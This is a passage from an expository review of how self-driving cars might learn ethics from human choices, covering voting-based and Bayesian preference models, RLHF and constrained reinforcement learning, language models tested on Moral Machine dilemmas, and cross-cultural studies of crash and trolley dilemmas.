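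Anderson and Anderson tested the program with 28 questions from four fields, including driving and medication reminders. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. But the program had already learned from 60% of those cases, and only two of the driving questions were new to it. One ethicist also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%).

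Anderson and Anderson think that machines should not make decisions that ethicists disagree about. A program that reminds patients to take their medicine can call a nurse when it faces such a decision, but a car that cannot stop can't hand the decision to a person.

### A vote by more than a million people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, start from that disagreement. Since philosophers have not settled on principles, they propose that the car should follow society's preferences once every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle it. They used data from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors to choose between two outcomes when a self-driving car's brakes fail. Their system has four steps:

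1. *Collect choices.* The data contain about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people. Each outcome is a list of 23 numbers, which include counts of 20 kinds of character (such as girl, male executive or dog) and whether they are passengers.
2. *Fit a model to each voter.* The software gives each voter a list of weights, *β*, one for each number. It chooses the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.
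3. *Average the weights* over all voters.
4. *Decide.* In a crash, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and takes the highest.

In the second step, the probability that a voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*))

Here *β* · (*x* − *z*) is the difference between the two outcomes' scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns that difference into a probability. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 84% if *x*'s score is higher by 1.

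The averaging happens in advance because a car could not consult a million models in a split second. Averaging can produce a result most voters would reject, as this invented example with three voters shows.

| Voter | Weight per pedestrian | Weight per passenger | Spare two pedestrians | Spare three passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | **2.0** | 1.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | **1.6** | 1.5 |
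| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | **2.7** |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | **1.8** |

Two of the three voters would spare the pedestrians, but the car spares the passengers because C's preference is strong enough to outweigh theirs. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that almost every common voting rule would pick the same winner, but the proof applies to the averaged model, not to the voters' first choices. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines this averaging step on its own.

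The averaged model chose the same outcome as a sample of the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. This comparison tests only the averaging. The team could not check the whole system the same way because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on a new dilemma.

The models of individual voters are the weaker part because each voter gave about 14 answers, fewer than the 23 weights the software had to estimate. Very different sets of weights could therefore fit the same voter's answers equally well. In simulations with artificial voters whose 10 true weights the team knew, the system found the right winner 84.3% of the time when each voter gave 30 answers and 92.4% of the time when each gave 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error in the individual models to cancel out across so many voters.

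### Estimating a person's values from a few answers

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, found a way to get more out of each answer. They describe the characters by shared features such as "old", "female" or "doctor", so that a choice about an elderly man also says something about elderly women. They also treat each person as a member of a group, such as a country, and assume that

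*w*ᵢ ~ Normal(*w*ᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here *w*ᵢ is one person's set of weights, *w*ᵍ is the group's average, and Σᵍ describes how much members differ and which weights tend to go together. Someone who gives infants a high weight probably gives pregnant women one too, so the model can estimate the second weight before that person has faced a case involving pregnancy. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with an initial estimate of each weight and revises it as answers come in.

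To test the model, Kim and colleagues fitted it to each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. It did better than three simpler versions, which lacked the group, the individual differences or the shared features, and its predictions improved as they added more people. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer to decide when the model predicted a near 50% chance of swerving. This suggests that the weights capture something about how people decide as well as what they choose.

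The method fills gaps in its data about a person with the views of similar people. If a Danish respondent has an unusual view about pregnancy that never came up in their eight answers, the model will assign them something close to the usual Danish view. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects more broadly to both this model and the voting system. "Utility" in these models measures only what people prefer, whereas utilitarian philosophers use the word for something valuable in itself. Even a model that predicted every vote correctly would therefore not show whether the voters were right.

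### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the system then trains to earn a high score from the reward model. Here the responses are three manoeuvres, which are staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. The trained component takes over and chooses between them when braking cannot prevent a collision.

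The team wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians on each path. Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one. The reward model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*R*(A) − *R*(B))))

where *R* is the score it gives to a manoeuvre. If A and B score the same, the raters should be equally likely to choose either, and if A leads by 2, they should choose it 88% of the time. Training adjusts *R* until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The learned score then made up 70% of the driving component's reward, and safety terms written by the designers made up the rest.

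Mbrice and colleagues compared the trained component with two sets of labels, which came from a written codebook rather than from the raters. The "Kantian" label was to stay on course in every scenario. The component learned this easily, which the team treats only as a check that the software works. The "utilitarian" label was the path with the fewest pedestrian casualties, which meant swerving left in 100 of the 200 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

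After training with human feedback, the component matched the utilitarian label in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Choosing at random would have matched about 13. When the team trained the component on the designers' reward alone, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. That peak was measured during training, not on the 40 test scenarios, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

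Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice and inaction to saving the most people, and that the component learned this preference faithfully. They say that human feedback teaches ethics "as humans live it". Two raters are too few to support a claim about humans in general, because we can't tell a widespread attitude from one person's quirk or carelessness. The team lists this as a limitation but still makes the general claim in the abstract.

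The component's mistakes also fit the explanation poorly. After training with human feedback, it still swerved right but never left. A reluctance to intervene should discourage both swerves equally. A preference for self-sacrifice could explain the pattern only if the self-sacrificing path was seldom on the left. A faulty reward model would explain it at least as well, and the paper is inconsistent on this point. According to one caption, the result comes from overfitting to "human preference noise", but according to the discussion, it is not "an artifact of model failure".

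A better experiment would use many more raters and show each scenario a second time with left and right reversed. If the raters' values produced the result, the component's choices should reverse too. The team would also need to compare the component's choices with the raters' choices on new scenarios, since the reported accuracy measures agreement with the codebook.

The higher score without human feedback is weak evidence about whether a car can learn ethics from people. The component learned to minimise casualties through a reward that the designers had written, and a planner could have done the same by counting the pedestrians on each path.

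### Learning to drive within an ethical limit

Li and Okhrin let the car learn how to drive but wrote the ethics themselves. Their ethical cost uses three terms from the Munich planner: average risk, inequality of risk and worst possible harm. In simulation, the software earns rewards for progress, suitable speed and smooth driving, and training looks for the policy that solves

maximise *J*(*π*) subject to *D*(*π*) ≤ *η*

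Here *π* is the driving policy, *J* its expected reward, *D* its expected ethical cost and *η* a limit set by the designers. The software enforces the limit by penalizing ethical cost, and it raises the penalty when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit.

High-risk moments are rare in recorded traffic, so software that trained on every moment equally often would learn little from them. Li and Okhrin's system more often replays moments whose reward or ethical cost it predicted badly. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded in American cities and tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average risk under the strictest limit. The "selfish" policy counted only risk to the car itself, and the standard policy had no ethical cost.

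| Policy | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical | **0.071** | **0.029** |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. The difference between the ethical and selfish policies was small compared with the variation between scenes, and under the loosest limit the selfish policy was slightly safer for the car. In one scene with a cyclist ahead and dense oncoming traffic, the ethical policy stayed behind the cyclist, while the policies it was compared with tried to overtake.

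The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can exceed it on one trip if it stays far enough below it on others. The designers' values also appear in the ordinary reward, where the penalty is 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for driving off the road, and 10 for hitting a vehicle. The ethical cost adds to these penalties, but people chose both sets of numbers, so the car has learned how to act on values it was given.

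### Language models and driving dilemmas

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of which discusses right and wrong, so they may pick up moral knowledge without a special survey. Kazuhiro Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) tested them on Moral Machine dilemmas. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) covered 52 models. Each model read pairs of crash descriptions, usually 10,000 or 50,000 pairs, and had to choose one crash from each pair.

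The researchers then calculated how far each factor shifted the choices. In the human data, the figure for humans over pets is about 0.6, which means people spared the human in about 80% of cases and the pet in 20%. Most models also favoured humans and larger groups, but often more strongly than people did. GPT-4's figures for both were above 0.9, so it spared the human or the larger group at least 95% of the time.

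This exaggeration makes no difference when only one factor is involved, because a car that follows the majority will choose the majority's option however small the majority is. It can matter when factors conflict. GPT-4's preference for pedestrians over passengers was about five times as strong as people's, while its preference for larger groups was only about one and a half times as strong. It may therefore sacrifice more passengers than people would to save a few pedestrians.

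Updates sometimes reversed a model's priorities. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. If a car relied on such a model, an ordinary software update could change whom the car protected without anyone deciding that it should.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of various models and combined nine factors into one distance from the average human answers. Larger models came closer, but slowly:

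*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

where *D* is the distance and *S* the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer, especially the small ones.

A model that is closer to people is not always better. On average, people favour the young (0.5), people of high status (0.3), the physically fit (0.2) and women (0.1). German law forbids a car to weight lives by such characteristics. A model that ignored all four and matched people exactly on everything else would be √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.62, from the human averages. The closest of the 52 models in the earlier study was at 0.6, so on this measure a model that obeyed the law would seem no better than one that broke it.

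The results also depend on how researchers word the question. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), GPT-3.5 tended to save the smaller group, whereas Takemoto had found that it tended to save the larger. The paper suggests that the instructions may explain the difference, since Takemoto had asked which case was "better for autonomous driving". *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages and found that most did not agree closely with people. The models did no worse overall in languages with little training text, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the models' judgements fit people's well in some languages and poorly in others, which is a problem because a car's choice of whom to hit should not depend on the language of its instructions.

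Most of this evidence predates today's strongest models. About 95% of the models in Takemoto's 2026 study came out in 2024 or 2025. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tests five frontier models on trolley-style dilemmas, with and without extended reasoning. It warns that its scenarios may end up in training data, which would make them a poor test of later models. Takemoto thinks memorised answers cannot explain his results, because his software creates new scenarios by combining factors. But a model's training data could also include articles about Moral Machine that report whom people prefer to spare, and the model could apply those findings to new scenarios.

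Speed is another obstacle, as it is for Waymo's vision-language model. In the earlier study, bin Ahmad and Takemoto note that the smaller models, which would be more practical in a car, are also the furthest from human judgements. Speed matters less once a car has stopped. The Cruise robotaxi stopped before it began to pull over, so a slow model could have had time to advise against moving if its input had shown that a pedestrian had disappeared in front of the car.

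### What the records leave out

A record of choices does not include people's reasons. Someone who spares a girl instead of a man may be thinking of the years she has left, or may believe that adults should protect children. Both reasons favour sparing the girl, but the first might not if she were terminally ill. A model fitted only to choices lacks the information needed to determine which reason applies to the new case. GenEth partly avoids this problem by having ethicists name the duties involved.

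Researchers can also test whether a model responds to reasons. *CARE-Drive* (2026) shows a vision-language model a driving scene, such as a cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal, with and without a list of human reasons. It then varies facts such as how soon an oncoming car would arrive or whether the passenger is in a hurry, and measures how the decision changes. This resembles the test with the dummy and the sandbag. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), whose tests include Moral Machine dilemmas, argues that models' explanations of their own choices help predict what they will do. But an explanation can predict a choice without justifying it.

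People also make moral mistakes, which a model may learn. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, whom Noothigattu and colleagues quote, suggest that combining many people's views could cancel out individual errors. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Surveying more people therefore helps correct careless mistakes, but it makes a shared prejudice look more certain.

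Surveys such as Moral Machine also leave out uncertainty. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm. A real planner might have to choose between a 60% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing two. Designers could multiply the learned weights by these probabilities, which gives 0.6 against 0.5 and favours the second path. But that assumes people treat risks in proportion to their probability, which the surveys didn't test. Respondents also didn't see what would happen if every car followed their choice. In Lin's helmet case, people might want the car to spare the rider without a helmet, but change their minds on learning that this could discourage riders from wearing helmets.

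Better surveys could include all of this, but people would have to answer more questions. In Noothigattu and colleagues' simulations, doubling the number of weights from 10 to 20 cut accuracy from 84.3% to 74.6% when each voter gave 30 answers. Kim and colleagues' method would recover some of that loss. Surveying smaller, better-informed groups may help too. Some of the same researchers worked with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, and asked donors, recipients, volunteers and staff to compare possible deliveries. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

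Recordings of real driving contain uncertainty and real consequences, but hardly any no-win cases. Waymo's record suggested that such cases occur at most once in 90 million miles. At that rate, a billion miles of similar driving would contain at most about 11. Those few recordings would show what startled people did with a second to react. Lin excuses a driver for such a reflex but not a programmer who builds it into a car, and training a car to copy it from recordings would be little better.

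Li and Okhrin replay rare events more often, but they cannot replay an event that nobody recorded. Engineers can simulate one, but then someone has to specify what the car should have done, which the car was supposed to learn from the recordings.

The argument's third premise is therefore much more plausible for ordinary driving than for no-win cases. Good drivers show every day how much room to leave a cyclist and when to slow down near a school, and millions of recordings can capture that.

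### Inspecting what a car has learned

Some models of learned ethics are easier to inspect than others. Noothigattu and colleagues' system produces 23 weights that anyone can read, and a regulator could delete the one for executives. But a fixed set of weights may be too simple. Anderson and Anderson report an earlier proof that adding up weighted duties cannot capture how duties interact. A large neural network can represent such interactions, but nobody can identify them by reading its parameters. For this reason, bin Ahmad and Takemoto consider language models a problem for life-and-death decisions.

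*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) cites research that looked inside neural networks and identified "moral neurons", which become active when a model reads ethical material. Finding these neurons still leaves researchers far from knowing what a network will do in a crash.

Testing from outside is more practical. A regulator could run thousands of pairs of simulated crashes that are identical except for one pedestrian's age. If the car chose differently within any pair, age must have affected its choice. These tests would check compliance with the European ban on weighting by personal characteristics better than the crash logs the regulation requires. The regulator would have to look at each pair, because a car that favoured the young in some settings and the old in others could appear neutral on average.

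### Learned judgement inside hard constraints

Designers can combine rules with learning. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest applying legal and ethical principles first and using the vote only when these leave more than one option. Designers could then add principles over time, and the vote would still settle any case the principles left open. Waymo's checking layer plays a similar role.

In the earlier example with two pedestrians, a cyclist and a barrier, a hard constraint against steering into uninvolved people rules out swerving into the cyclist. A learned model then chooses between hitting the pedestrians and hitting the barrier. Even if the model had learned a prejudice against cyclists, it could not steer the car into this one. But the constraint does not protect the pedestrians or the passenger, so their safety depends on the learned model in the kind of case where its training data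 are weakest.

Designers also have to decide what information the learned model receives. They could give it only a few numbers for each path, such as how many people are at risk, how great the risk is and whether they were already in danger. That would make a ban on ranking people much easier to enforce. Deleting the labels for age and sex would not be enough, because a model that still received camera images could estimate a person's age from height and gait. Using only a few numbers would also suit a decision that the car must make in milliseconds.

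A model with such a short list of inputs would not have helped the woman under the Cruise robotaxi, because "someone is under the car" would not have been on the list. Only a model with access to the whole scene could notice what the designers left out, but such a model is slower and harder to check. A car could use the narrow model during a crash and the broader one after it has stopped. If the broader model could only keep the car still and call a person, its false alarms would usually cause only a delay, though a few could lead to a second crash.

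## How and why answers differ across cultures and beliefs

The ethics a car learned from people's choices would depend on whose choices its designers collected. Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system and the tests of language models both used data from the Moral Machine website. The researchers who built the site wanted to know what people around the world would choose and how much their choices would vary by country.

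### How Moral Machine worked

The site opened in English in June 2016 and added nine more languages the following winter. It went viral, partly because its results page showed visitors which characters they had spared most often and let them share this with friends. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories.

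A session had 13 dilemmas. In each one, the car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. The groups had one to five members, drawn from the site's 20 kinds of character. One dilemma was entirely random. The other 12 tested six factors, with two dilemmas per factor: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or large people, and high or low social status. In every dilemma, the site randomly varied three more factors: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas.

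To measure the effect of age, the team compared how often respondents spared the younger and older groups. When choosing between the two, respondents spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old 25.5%, a gap of 49 percentage points, or 0.49. Statisticians call this gap an average marginal component effect. Because the site assigned the other features at random, they balance out over many dilemmas, so the gap must come from age.

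The team compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenes without crossing signals, because a passenger cannot cross on a red light. For social status, it compared only executives and homeless people.

### What respondents preferred

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Compared with a lone adult, respondents were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl and 16 points less likely to spare a lone cat. They cared very little whether the car had to swerve. The figure for staying on course was 0.06, meaning they chose it in 53% of cases. Lawlor and the designers of RSS would give far more weight to whether the car has to swerve.

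The order of these preferences depends partly on the site's design, because its dilemmas nearly always set young against old and humans against pets. Awad and colleagues expect that if half of the dilemmas had set like against like, such as children on both sides, the figures for age, species, sex, fitness and status would have been half as large, while the figure for numbers would have stayed the same. The figure for age would then have been about 0.25, below the preference for pedestrians who cross legally. The team considers this a less fair comparison, but it means that the third-place ranking for sparing the young applies to dilemmas that set young directly against old.

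About 70% of respondents were men, and most respondents were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. To see how much this mattered, the team reweighted the American answers to match the census by age, sex, income and education. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. This method works only if the women who visited the site think like the women who did not, and the team did not reweight the answers from any other country.

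### Offering equal treatment as an option

Visitors to Moral Machine who thought a car should ignore sex had no way to say so, since every dilemma ended with one group dead. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this format produced visitors' preferences for some kinds of people over others. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they asked 2,352 people, recruited to resemble the American and British populations, how self-driving cars should be programmed. Half had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat both equally.

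In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other factor except the number of people at risk, where most respondents still wanted the car to save more people.

People may have picked the third option because it was the only one that did not mention killing, so Bigman and Gray ran a second study of 843 Americans. In this study, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it when the feature was sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) or status (84.7%). But when the feature was whether people were crossing the road legally, 53.1% wanted the car to spare those who obeyed the law.

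Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, answered that the two studies used different methods. Moral Machine presents particular crashes that differ in nine ways at once, whereas Bigman and Gray asked about eight general policies, one at a time. This is a fair point, and the two sets of answers are compatible. Someone can want a policy of ignoring age, as German law requires, and still hope that the car happens to miss the child. But Bigman and Gray's question is closer to the one a designer has to answer, because designers write policies. However, a policy of treating people equally, like the German ban, does not determine which way the car should steer.

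Their study also addresses the criticism that Moral Machine's users were disproportionately young men. Its sample was much more representative, yet the preferences of people who had to choose closely matched those on the website. The surplus of young men therefore probably did little to distort the American and British results, while the format of the question affected answers far more.

### Three groups of countries

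To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 that had at least 100 respondents and described each with nine numbers, one per factor. They rescaled each number to show how far the country lay from the average country, then used an algorithm that repeatedly joins the most similar countries or groups. Three large clusters emerged:

- The *Western* cluster contains North America and much of Europe. Its respondents had a somewhat stronger preference for staying on course.
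- The *Eastern* cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were weaker there.
- The *Southern* cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. Respondents there had stronger preferences for the young, women, the fit and people of high status, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

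The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters. Language does not seem to explain the clusters, since they changed little when the team used only answers from people who looked at the pictures without opening the written description.

The group labels describe their members only loosely. When the team divided the countries into nine groups instead of three, 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural region in their group. That is much higher than random grouping would produce, but there were many exceptions. For example, Vietnam and Tunisia were grouped with the United States and Britain, and Brazil was grouped with Russia and Poland.

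### How large the differences are

Rescaling makes clusters easier to find, but it also makes small differences look large. The table gives the approximate range across the 130 countries, first in the original units and then as the share of choices that went to the favoured side.

| Favoured side | Effect, lowest to highest country | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% |
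| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| High status over low | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% |
| Legal crossing over illegal | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63–73% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% |
| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53–63% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% |
| Staying over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50–55% |

Countries therefore almost always prefer the same option and differ mainly in how strongly they prefer it. For example, the share of choices that spared the young over the old ranged from about 70% in the country with the weakest preference for the young to about 80% in the country with the strongest.

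A rough calculation from these ranges suggests that at least nine-tenths of the variation in single choices is within countries rather than between them. Suppose half of all countries spared the young 70% of the time and the other half 80%, which exaggerates the spread. If a choice counts as 1 when it spares the young and 0 when it does not, the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The gap between the two halves contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 of this, or about 1.3%. For humans and pets, where the range is widest, the same calculation gives about 5%. Some of the variation within countries is disagreement between people, and some arises because the same person answers differently when other details of the crash change.

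Part of the apparent gap between countries is also noise. The smallest sample had 101 people. If each completed one session, they made 202 choices about age, so the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. That is as wide as the whole range between countries.

As with the language models, differences in how strongly people hold a preference matter mainly when factors conflict. Respondents in two countries might all favour young people and larger groups, but disagree about whether to spare one child or two pensioners.

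### Explanations for the differences

Awad and colleagues used rank correlations to compare the preferences with other facts about each country. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put countries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Measure of the country | Preference | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | More characters | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | The young | 0.43 | 87 |
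| Rule of law | Legal crossing | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per person | Legal crossing | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | High status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival | Women | 0.29 | 104 |

*Individualism* measures how far a culture emphasises personal freedom and achievement over belonging to a group. The team suggests that collectivist cultures teach respect for older people, which would weaken the preference for saving the young. That is plausible, but the team's suggestion that individualist cultures have a stronger preference for saving more lives because they value each individual life is less convincing. One could just as easily have predicted that collectivist cultures would be more willing to sacrifice one person for the group.

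The *rule of law* score measures how well people think their country's laws and institutions work. People in countries with a higher score were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed on red. The effect is modest, with each standard deviation increase in the score going with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in the preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally. The team thinks that people in countries with weaker institutions see rules broken more often and punished less, and so become more tolerant of rule-breaking. Since the preference was equally strong in all three clusters, the pattern must come mostly from differences between countries in the same cluster.

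In countries with more *economic inequality*, respondents favoured executives over homeless people more strongly. They may have grown used to unequal treatment, or a general belief in equality may reduce both inequality and this preference. Awad and colleagues also mention that wealthier people were probably over-represented among respondents, especially in unequal countries, so some of them may have been favouring people like themselves.

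The preference for sparing women was stronger where women's health and survival were better relative to men's. The team interprets this to mean that people are more willing to treat men as expendable in societies that devalue women's lives less.

All of these are correlations between national averages. A correlation of 0.30 means that one ranking accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.50 means 25%. Countries with a common history also tend to resemble each other in many ways, so 87 countries provide less evidence than 87 unrelated cases would. In the team's own results, for example, the more distant a population's ancestry was from that of the United States, the more its choices differed from American ones, with a correlation of 0.58. The patterns are still evidence against the idea that visitors clicked at random, since random clicks would not produce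 such correlations.

### Trolley cases in 42 countries

Some visitors to the same website also answered three traditional trolley problems. *Switch* is Thomson's bystander case, and *Footbridge* is the one with the heavy man. In *Loop*, which lies between them, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 responses. Averaged over countries, 81% of respondents would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country, but the percentages varied, and people in China and Japan were among the least willing to sacrifice anyone. Americans were among the most willing in the West, so studies that compare them with Chinese or Japanese people exaggerate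 the gap between East and West.

The team's explanation relies on *relational mobility*, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. It goes as follows:

1. Where relational mobility is low, people keep the same friends and colleagues for life, so it costs a lot to lose their trust.
2. People distrust someone who would kill one person to save five.
3. It is therefore more costly to hold or express that view where relational mobility is low.
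4. So fewer people there will endorse the sacrifice.

In the 23 countries with data on relational mobility, relational mobility correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The association remained after controls for individualism, national income and religiosity. It was stronger in Asia, at 0.95 for Switch, but the reported significance level implies that this figure is based on only about six countries.

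The second step is the weak one, because researchers had tested it only in Western countries. Awad and colleagues allowed, in the title of a later reply to critics, that perhaps only the Footbridge sacrifice makes a bad impression. If so, the theory predicts a strong correlation in Footbridge and little or none in Switch, yet the two correlations are almost equal. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* found no link between relational mobility and some other moral attitudes, namely how far people excuse bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging or false benefit claims.

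In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues published a study of similar dilemmas in 45 countries, using participants recruited by laboratories. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, people in all 45 countries were more willing to sacrifice one person in the switch case than in the footbridge case. This matters because the 42-country sample was even more lopsided than the main Moral Machine sample. Of the people who described themselves, 75% were men and 75% were under 32. Bago's team found no strong association between individualism and people's judgements, so the link between individualism and saving more people in Moral Machine may not hold outside that experiment.

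Awad and colleagues think such a universal order must come from basic processes of human thought. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a 2025 study, objects that they offer no evidence for this. The order could also exist because every culture has learned the same norm against using a person as a tool.

Evidence from small communities with little exposure to Western schooling or media would help decide between these explanations, but it is scarce and mixed. *Beyond Trolleyology* cites a study in which people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to choose the utilitarian option. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of that option among a farming people in Nicaragua.

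Results from larger countries are not always consistent either. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* found that Russians were less willing to sacrifice one person than Americans, Canadians and Britons were, and it describes Russian culture as having features of Eastern collectivism. A larger study comparing Russians and Americans did not find that difference.

### When people with the same values give different answers

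Two people can agree about what matters and still choose differently. Suppose both believe that someone who takes a needless risk should bear more of the danger. One lives where the pedestrian light turns green every minute and hardly anyone crosses on red, and so chooses to spare the pedestrian who waited for green. The other lives where the light has been broken for months and people cross when they can. This person doesn't consider crossing on red reckless, and so ignores the signal when choosing whom to spare.

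This difference in road customs fits the association with the rule of law just as well as a difference in values would. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask respondents how unusual and how dangerous it is to cross on red where they live, then compare people who give the same answers. They could also tell respondents why the pedestrian crossed.

Differences in factual beliefs can also make answers differ. Moral Machine stipulates that everyone in the chosen group will die. A respondent who knows that seat belts and airbags save most people in a crash at city speeds may doubt this and sacrifice the passengers, expecting them to survive. If people in one country trust the safety of cars more than people in another do, their answers will differ even if they value passengers equally. A study could check for this by asking respondents how likely they thought each group was to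 survive.

The format of the question can produce differences too. Respondents who opened the written descriptions on Moral Machine had stronger preferences than those who looked only at the pictures, perhaps because some people who saw only the pictures didn't notice that a figure was an executive or an athlete. Bigman and Gray's results show that adding a third option, equal treatment, can change answers much more. They studied only Britain and the United States, so their work doesn't show whether equal treatment would be as popular in, say, Japan or Colombia. If it were, much of the variation in preferences about status and sex might disappear.

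A refusal to sacrifice someone is also ambiguous, because the person may think killing is wrong or may dislike intervening in anything. *Beyond Trolleyology* recommends the CNI model, which uses several versions of each dilemma to separate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. Researchers have used it to compare Americans with Japanese people. Most of the cross-national evidence comes from simpler questions, which don't allow researchers to make these distinctions.

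### Religion, politics and moral theory

Almost half a million Moral Machine respondents also answered questions about themselves, including how religious they were and their political views. Researchers compared the most religious quarter with the least religious, and the most progressive quarter with the most conservative. All four groups leaned the same way as everyone else on all nine factors.

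More religious respondents were somewhat more inclined to spare humans over pets and pedestrians over passengers. They cared less about whether pedestrians were crossing legally and how fit people were. The size of these differences is unclear because the reported units are inconsistent. The published article gives the effect on sparing humans as 0.09% for each standard deviation of religiosity, but the accepted manuscript by Awad and colleagues gives it as 0.09, without the percent sign. An effect of 0.09% would be negligible, while 0.09 read as a change in probability would be nine percentage points, nearly half the whole range between countries.

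The question measured how religious people were, not which religion they followed. The clusters suggest that religion alone explains little. Catholic Spain and Italy are in the Western cluster, while Catholic Latin America is in the Southern one. The Eastern cluster includes both Muslim and Confucian countries.

Professional philosophers also disagree about these dilemmas. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 63% accepted or leaned towards diverting the trolley, and 22% towards pushing the man off the footbridge. The averages in the 42-country study were higher, at 81% and 51%. The philosophers were older and answered differently worded questions, so their training in moral theory may not explain the gap. In both groups, more people supported diverting the trolley than pushing the man.

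### What religious and philosophical traditions say

Scholars in several traditions discussed cases like these long before cars existed. Their texts show which distinctions each tradition has reasons to draw, but not what believers today would choose.

The Muslim jurist al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, considered a sinking ship whose passengers could save themselves by throwing one person overboard. He ruled this out because it would save only a limited number of people, not the whole community, and he denied that drawing lots could justify it. He did allow shooting at an enemy that uses Muslim captives as a shield, but only if shooting was necessary, was certain to work, and would save the whole community. The estimates made by a car's planner could hardly meet the condition of certainty.

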